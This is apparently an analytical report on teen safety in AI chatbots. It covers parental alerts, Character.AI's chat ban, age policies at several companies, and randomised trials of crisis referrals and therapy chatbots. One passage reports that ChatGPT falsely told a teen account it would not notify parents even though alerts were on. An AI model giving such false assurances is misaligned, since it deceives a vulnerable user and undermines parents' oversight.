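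A later test makes the history explanation less convincing. In October, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which renamed itself the Center for Countering Digital Harm in 2026, linked four pairs of parent and teen accounts and waited at least a day before starting the test. Each teen account asked 30 questions, a third of them about suicide and self-harm. According to Brinsa, in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, the parents in the UK and Ireland received alerts within 15 minutes of the first such questions. The parents in the United States and Canada received none during at least five days of checking.

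So an account doesn't always need weeks of history. All of Common Sense Media's accounts were in California, so location may matter, but four pairs are far too few to tell. No parent received an alert about eating disorders, even though OpenAI had recently added such alerts.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) repeats the group's summary that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases. The group was probably counting conversations, since two of the four parents were alerted. Three alerts followed 40 opening questions about suicide and self-harm, including one sent during a later round. The count by parent is more useful to a family, because one prompt alert may be enough to make a parent check on their child. By that count, the system worked half the time, even though the test questions were among the bluntest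 it is likely to receive.

An alert may be missing because a reviewer reasonably decided that a question about self-harm didn't show acute distress, rather than because the system malfunctioned. Outsiders can't see which conversations reached a reviewer. Still, Common Sense Media found that some mental health apps built for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure. These apps have fewer users, a larger share of whom are at risk, so false alarms are easier to manage.

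In one test, ChatGPT told the user of a 16-year-old's account that it would not contact parents, although parental alerts were switched on. A teenager might confide in it only because of that assurance, then learn that it was false when a parent came to check on them.

### When home is unsafe

One of Common Sense Media's invented users was a 14-year-old girl who lived with an abusive father. She disclosed suicidal thoughts and said he would hurt her if the chatbot contacted him. The testers counted the missing alert as a failure, as they did the other missing alerts. But an alert sent only to her father might have been worse than no alert, and it would have been better to urgently connect her with someone else.

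Adam's Law makes an exception for such cases, but the exception is difficult to apply. The reviewer has to see the messages about the father as well as those about suicide, and the girl may have written them weeks apart or never mentioned him. A reviewer also can't telephone a teacher or look at school records before deciding, as a social worker might.

A company could ask for a second contact, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, when a family links its accounts. That would help a girl whose mother is merely hard to talk to, but it would do less for one whose father controls the set-up and chooses the contact. A direct link to a helpline or child protection service is safer for her because it doesn't depend on anyone in the house.

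A less dramatic case is probably more common. A teenager's parents may love him but still react badly to an alert, by shouting or taking away his phone. If he expects that, he may unlink the account or move to a chatbot his parents don't know about. Testing whether alerts arrive or counting how many the company sends can't detect this.

### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat

Character.AI made the most drastic change. In October 2025, it announced that it would remove open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower that cap. It apologised to its teenage users for removing a central feature. In place of chat, it offered them Stories, interactive fiction in which the user picks characters and a premise and chooses what happens next. To identify minors, it combined its own age model with outside tools, including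 Persona.

The change removed long private romances with characters, the situation in which Sewell Setzer allegedly came to harm. It also made disclosure much less likely, because a girl choosing between two doors in a guided story has little opportunity to say that she is thinking of suicide. Character.AI's count of minors in crisis would therefore fall sharply even if just as many were in crisis as before.

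There is very little public evidence about where these users went or what they lost. Many could easily have switched to ChatGPT, which 40% of children aged 9 to 17 mentioned using in Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, far more than named any other chatbot. The survey doesn't measure how many banned users did so. Some may have given a false age, found another companion app or spent the time with friends.

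Whether a ban helps depends heavily on how many banned users move to other chatbots and how safe those chatbots are. Suppose 1,000 teenagers use a companion chatbot that gives a dangerous reply to 2% of them each month, so 20 are exposed. The company bans them all, and 400 move to a smaller rival that gives a dangerous reply to 6%. Now 24 are exposed, though the original company can truthfully report none. At these invented rates, the ban reduces exposure only if fewer than a third of the users move to the rival. The worry that users will move to a less safe chatbot is plausible, since fewer than half of the companion chatbots that Brewster's team tested had a published policy on self-harm. If the 400 moved instead to a general assistant that performed better than the original app, the ban would protect them too.

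Some users will also have lost support they valued, especially those who had confided in nobody else. The loss could be worst when access ends, particularly for a teenager who regards the character as a friend or partner. A company could soften it by warning users beforehand, letting them save old chats and helping them find a human to talk to. How much any of this protects a distressed teenager is unknown.

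The company's later troubles make the ban even harder to study. Character.AI announced in October 2026 that it had filed for bankruptcy and would close the platform if it found no suitable buyer (*An Update on Character.ai*, 2026). *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company described its business as unsustainable even without its legal costs. The company had also made the product worse while trying to save money. A fall in use during 2026 could have come from the ban, the lawsuits that preceded it, the company's financial problems or the worse product.

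The bankruptcy has created a further risk for former users. By late November, the leading bid for the app and its stored chats was $10 million, and Brinsa reports that the deal depended on a court order allowing the chats to be sold without asking users to consent again. The company says users can delete their accounts, but a teenager who confided in a character in 2024 and has since stopped using the app may not hear of the sale in time.

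### Anthropic, Google and Meta

The largest companies disagree about whether minors should use their chatbots. Anthropic doesn't allow anyone under 18 to use Claude. In December 2025, it said that it already reviewed accounts whose users stated they were under 18, and that it was developing a classifier to detect subtler signs of age. The ban avoids the need for a teen version, but a 16-year-old who gets in anyway has no parental controls. The ban also doesn't stop minors from using Claude's models through another company's product.

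Google offers one version of Gemini for children under 13, whose accounts a parent manages, and another for teenagers. Common Sense Media's *Google’s Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) rated both high risk. It found that they failed to recognise serious mental health symptoms and looked like the adult product with extra safety features. The tests date from September 2025, so they were run on older models.

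In January 2026, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters on its apps until a new version with parental controls was ready, but that they could still use its general assistant. The suspension covered users who had given a teenager's date of birth and those Meta suspected of being teenagers based on its age prediction. It applied to the kind of product that did worst in scripted tests, but teenagers can still confide in the assistant.

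These differences don't allow a good comparison between a ban, a teen version and a partial ban, because the companies also attract different users and run different models. A teenager who lies about her age to use Claude probably differs from one whose father set up Gemini for her. Many teenagers also use several chatbots.

### What a sound evaluation would need

A company could learn far more by introducing a safeguard in stages and choosing the order at random. If it planned to bring improved parental alerts to 40 regions over a year, it could start with ten chosen at random, add ten more every three months, and use the regions still waiting as the comparison. Every region would eventually get the alerts, which makes the delay easier to justify, at least while nobody knows whether they help. A new model or a celebrity's death would affect early and late regions alike, so the company wouldn't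 mistake either for an effect of the alerts.

Companies already stagger their releases for technical reasons. OpenAI moved teen accounts to ChatGPT for Teens gradually and planned to start age prediction in the EU a few weeks later than elsewhere. But serious self-harm injuries are too rare for a change to be detectable in a few weeks, and Europe differs from the United States in too many ways to serve as a control group.

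Data on outcomes has to come from outside the app. Hospitals can count emergency visits for self-harm by region and age. Researchers can anonymously survey teenagers about whether they told an adult about suicidal thoughts, how the adult reacted, and whether an alert made home feel safer or more dangerous. For age prediction, researchers should also ask adults misclassified as minors whether they verified their age, stayed in the teen version or stopped using ChatGPT.

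Researchers also need to follow teenagers who leave a chatbot. Volunteers could allow software on their phones to record which chatbots they open and how long they use them, but not what they write. Teenagers with something to hide would be less likely to volunteer, so researchers should combine these records with confidential monthly surveys.

Finally, the comparison should include every teenager in a region that was offered the safeguard, whether or not the family used it. Parents who link their accounts are probably already more attentive, and their children might do better even if no alert arrived. If researchers compared linked teenagers with unlinked ones, they would credit the software with the effect of the parents' attention.

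## Randomised trials of crisis referral and chatbot support

Three randomised trials have tested crisis referrals online. Each compared an ordinary referral with a fuller one, and none included a group that received no referral.

### Asking people why they won't call

The closest trial to a test of a chatbot's crisis banner took place on Koko, an app where users post anonymously about stressful situations and help one another see them differently. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, followed 39,450 people who joined in August and September 2017. Koko randomly assigned each of them one of two versions of the app at sign-up. Its classifiers later flagged 1,580 of them for posts that suggested a crisis, with human moderators handling the uncertain cases. Koko didn't record ages, but the average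 age in a separate survey of its users was 18, so many of the 1,580 were probably minors.

Every flagged user saw a list of crisis services. The control group then returned to the app. The app asked the other group how likely they were to try the services, and only 21.8% answered "very likely". The rest could open a menu of common reasons for not calling and read a short reply to each. Someone who feared that a call would bring the police, for example, learned that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

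Several hours later, Koko asked both groups whether they had tried any of the services. In the group with the extra messages, 48.9% said yes, compared with 39.8% of the control group, or about one more person for every 11 who got the extra messages.

The main weakness is that only 652 people (41.3%) answered. If everyone who didn't answer had used no service, the rates would be 20.5% in the intervention group and 16.1% in the control group, or one more person in 23. The effect would disappear if 40% of the missing control users had tried a service and only 33% of the missing intervention users had. There is no particular reason to expect that pattern, but the data can't rule it out.

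The answers may also be unreliable. Some users had told Koko that they weren't in crisis, yet among those who replied, 40.7% later said they had used a crisis service. The researchers suspect that some of the denials were false. Some people may also have counted a glance at a website as using the service.

Because both groups saw the list, the trial can't show whether a hotline message has any effect by itself. Some of the 39.8% would have called a helpline anyway. The results do suggest that the way an app makes a referral matters. People who opened more of the replies were no more likely to use a service, so simply being asked "how likely are you to try this?" could account for much of the effect.

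Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023), in *Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources*, ran a similar trial with people whom social media platforms had flagged as possibly in crisis. Some got the number of the 988 crisis line, and others got a one-minute interactive response. People in the second group were twice as likely to report using the resources offered, and their hopelessness fell somewhat more over the next ten minutes. Robert Morris, who co-founded Koko, co-wrote both papers.

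### A trial that recorded clicks

The Dutch suicide prevention helpline tried the same idea on its website, where researchers could record what people did. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, 2024) reports on 1,222 visitors aged 16 or over who had severe suicidal thoughts and little wish to contact the helpline. All of them gave a reason for their reluctance, most often that their problems weren't serious enough. Half then read a message tailored to that reason, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help, while the others read general advice. Everyone could then press a button to go to the helpline or one to leave.

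| Trial | People with results | Ordinary referral | Fuller referral | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jaroszewski and colleagues | 652 of 1,580 | 39.8% | 48.9% | Users said they had tried a service |
| Cohen and colleagues | Not in the abstract | 38.6% | 78.0% | Users said they had used the resources |
| Van der Burgt | 772 of 1,222 | 35.7% | 33.1% | Users clicked through to the helpline |

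The tailored message had no detectable effect on clicks, but people who read it rated themselves as more likely to contact the helpline later (2.78 against 2.55 on a five-point scale). If the Dutch team had relied on these ratings, it would have reported a success, which is a reason to be wary of the 78% in the social media trial.

The Dutch result doesn't clearly refute this, though, because both groups had to explain their reluctance. If being asked helps, both groups benefited. Fewer than 10% of people who take the helpline's self-test normally continue to its contact page. In the trial, at least 20% of each group clicked through, even counting everyone who dropped out as a refusal. Study volunteers may be unusually willing, but a direct question and a choice between two buttons would cost a chatbot company almost nothing to try.

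### From a message to a conversation

Other research on online crisis messages is mostly weaker. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals with suicid-related thoughts* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies of adults, three of which were on messages sent to people at risk online. Only the Dutch study was randomised. In another, volunteers replied to suicidal posts on an Israeli website. About 70% of the 116 responses they received were positive, but people who disliked the message may not have written back.

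Search engines are even harder to study, because a search about suicide doesn't show that the searcher is suicidal. Spahn and colleagues excluded studies that identified people by their searches. Age is another obstacle on social media. *Recruitment of Participants and Delivery of Online Mental Health Resources*, a pilot randomised trial on Tumblr, had to exclude many profiles because of restrictions on age, language and privacy.

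Most of the helpline studies in the review compared callers before and after a call. They nearly always found less distress afterwards, but people tend to call at their worst moments, and some would have felt better an hour later anyway. One reviewed trial sent half of its 421 participants to a website for men about depression and suicide. Suicidal thoughts fell equally in both groups, so a before-and-after comparison of the website group alone could have misleadingly suggested that the website helped.

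These results apply only partly to chatbots. Among Koko users who were unlikely to call, the most common reason was "I just want to chat" (53.1%). A chatbot offers that, so users may prefer to keep talking to it rather than follow its referral, especially if it is a companion chatbot that stays in character. On the other hand, a chatbot can do more than a menu of five reasons. It can ask a teenager why she doesn't want to call, respond to her reason, and ask again twenty minutes later. A company could test whether this gets more teenagers to contact a helpline by running a trial much like Koko's.

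### Chatbots as treatment

Trials of support chatbots test whether talking to one makes people feel better. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes the first clinical trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot. The university's researchers tested the chatbot, Therabot, on adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Of 210 people, 106 used Therabot and the rest were on a waiting list. The users' symptoms improved significantly, according to the results in *NEJM AI*.

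The Therabot trial excluded anyone under 18 and anyone in treatment for active suicidality, according to its register entry, Veeva's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety and Eating Disorders*. Participants could evidently still have suicidal thoughts, and Therabot had an on-screen prompt for reaching crisis help. Staff also monitored the trial, stepping in 15 times over safety concerns and correcting 13 inappropriate responses, according to CTBH's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, a summary from a research centre on technology and behavioural health. So the trial tested a chatbot under staff supervision, which a teenager using a companion app doesn't have.

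*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, 2026), a larger trial, found improvements in anxiety, depression and wellbeing among distressed university students. According to ReachMD, the trial divided 995 students aged 18 to 35 between a conversational AI, face-to-face group therapy and a waiting list for 12 weeks. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reports that the investigators think such systems probably work best as an early step or an addition to other care.

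The trials are encouraging for depression but not for anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled ten studies on depression and found an average benefit of 0.40 standard deviations, which means a typical chatbot user ends up less depressed than about 65% of the comparison group. The eight studies on anxiety showed almost no effect. Longer use may not help. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* that a year's access to a chatbot didn't reduce anxiety or depression in new and expectant mothers.

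One small trial bears more directly on general assistants. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires only. Both chatbots reduced depression compared with questionnaires only, and the difference between them was too small to distinguish from chance. ChatGPT may therefore help adults with low mood. This result does not establish how it responds to someone in a crisis, and the average improvement could hide serious harm to a few people.

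Researchers often exclude suicidal people from trials of digital treatment because they fear that a participant will come to harm. Jaroszewski, Arcese and colleagues, in *Exclusion of Participants with Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors*, want researchers to justify their cut-offs in advance, check risk repeatedly and report who was turned away. Jaroszewski, Bailen and colleagues describe a less restrictive trial of a smartphone treatment for body dysmorphic disorder, which admitted people with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour and excluded only those with active suicidal thoughts in the past month. Its criteria would still exclude the teenagers who matter most for this report, those who have active suicidal thoughts now.

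### A trial in suicidal adolescents

*Feasibility trial of a single session of crisis response planning* randomly assigned 51 adolescents aged 14 to 18 with recent suicidal thoughts to one of three single sessions. One was a chat-based version of crisis response planning, which helps a person prepare to get through a suicidal crisis. According to the UIC College of Medicine, the participants found the chat version more appropriate than the control session, and at follow-up about 40% no longer reported having had suicidal thoughts in the past week.

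That 40% can't be attributed to the chat. Suicidal thoughts come and go, and with about 17 teenagers in each group, the trial could have detected only a very large difference between the sessions. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) nevertheless presents the study as evidence that text-based help can effectively support suicidal adolescents. The study does show that they will take part in a randomised trial. It tested one structured session, which is very different from months of open-ended conversation with ChatGPT.

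### Loneliness and dependence

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the largest trial of ordinary chatbot use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people (average age 39.9) to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to type or speak to one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

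Loneliness fell slightly overall, but people also socialised less. Since everyone used a chatbot, the researchers can't tell whether ChatGPT or the holidays caused either change. The voice versions were associated with slightly less loneliness and emotional dependence than typing. However, this comparison doesn't rest on random assignment alone, because the analysis adjusted for time spent chatting, and people given a voice version chatted for longer.

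Heavier users ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, and this result attracts the most concern. But although the trial was randomised, participants chose how long to chat, so this is only a correlation. As in the surveys, loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the reverse. The average user also spent just over five minutes a day chatting, and the heaviest under 28 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about teenagers who talk to a character for hours.

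In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants either talked to the companion chatbot Replika or played word games for 21 days. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the study had 183 participants, and four weeks after it ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. This is mild evidence against treating every companion chatbot as addictive, but people told to use Replika for a study may differ a great deal from those who seek it out because they are lonely.

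### Why a trial can't count deaths

None of these trials was designed to detect a change in suicide deaths, because such deaths are rare. Van der Burgt cites about 703,000 suicide deaths worldwide in 2019, which is roughly 9 in every 100,000 people. Rates among teenagers vary by country, and a lower rate would make a change even harder to detect.

If a company gave a million users its ordinary safeguard and another million a better one that prevented a fifth of suicides, it would expect 90 deaths in the first group and 72 in the second after a year. Chance alone would typically move the gap by about 13 deaths, so a gap of 18 could easily be luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standard, the company would need 3.9 million people in each group.

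ChatGPT has enough users for that. But it is very optimistic to assume that a safeguard would prevent a fifth of all suicides among users, because it can only help people who show the chatbot that they are in danger. If a tenth of the users who would otherwise die by suicide showed this, and the safeguard saved a fifth of them, suicides would fall by 2%. The trial would then need about 860 million people, and no company has that many teenage users.

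A company could study only the users its classifier flags, whose risk is higher. If, hypothetically, one in 1,000 of them died each year, a trial would need about 700,000 users to detect a 20% fall in deaths. Researchers would still have to match those users' accounts to death records in many countries, including accounts that teenagers had opened under false names.

Trials need far fewer participants when they measure outcomes closer to the conversation. The table uses the same 80% standard. The rates for deaths, suicidal thoughts and crisis services are based on published figures. The other rates and all the improvement sizes except the last are invented.

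| Outcome | Ordinary version | Better version | People needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death by suicide within a year | 9 per 100,000 | 7.2 per 100,000 | 7.8 million |
| Suicide attempt within a year, high-risk users | 5% | 4% | 13,500 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 20% | 16% | 2,900 |
| Telling a trusted adult | 30% | 40% | 700 |
| Using a crisis service | 39.8% | 48.9% | 930 |

The 20% comes from CDC data on US high school students who had considered suicide, reported in AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026). Trials of this size are realistic, since *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* cites an online trial of a short depression programme with 2,452 adolescents. But dropouts increase the number of participants needed. At Koko's response rate, a trial would have to start with about 2,250 flagged users to get 930 answers about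 crisis services.

Telling a trusted adult is probably the most useful of these outcomes for minors, provided that researchers also ask how the adult reacted.

### Withholding a safeguard at random

The ethical objection to randomised trials is that if a company believes a crisis referral might save a life, it shouldn't choose at random which suicidal 15-year-olds see one. These teenagers are in no state to weigh the risks of an experiment, and may not know they are in one.

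Koko avoided the worst of this problem by showing the referral list to everyone. It also let users who said they were very likely to call skip the extra messages, because the researchers thought it unethical to delay them. This limited the analysis, because nobody asked the control group how likely they were to call, so the researchers couldn't directly compare the reluctant users in each group.

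The same approach would work for chatbots. A company could compare a plain helpline banner with a banner followed by a question about what makes calling hard. It could also compare two wordings of an alert to parents. Nobody would be denied help known to be better, because experts don't yet know which version is. An independent board could watch the results and stop the trial if one group did clearly worse. Giving everyone the new version at once would expose every user to a possible mistake and teach the company much less.

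A trial comparing two versions of a referral wouldn't reveal whether both were equally useless or equally off-putting. A trial against no referral would, but few ethics boards would allow one for users who had openly disclosed suicidal thoughts. It might be defensible for ambiguous messages, such as a sad scene in a story, because many chatbots currently show nothing in response and a banner could annoy a young writer as easily as help her.

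Consent is harder to settle. Koko's users had agreed to terms that allowed research on their posts, and Harvard's ethics board approved the analysis of existing data. Koko divided users into groups with the same tool it used to test things like colour schemes. Jaroszewski and colleagues ask how much users should know about such experiments. The Dutch helpline asked every participant for consent, which is more respectful but excludes people who don't want to join a study. Requiring a parent's permission for minors would also exclude teenagers who have told nobody at home.
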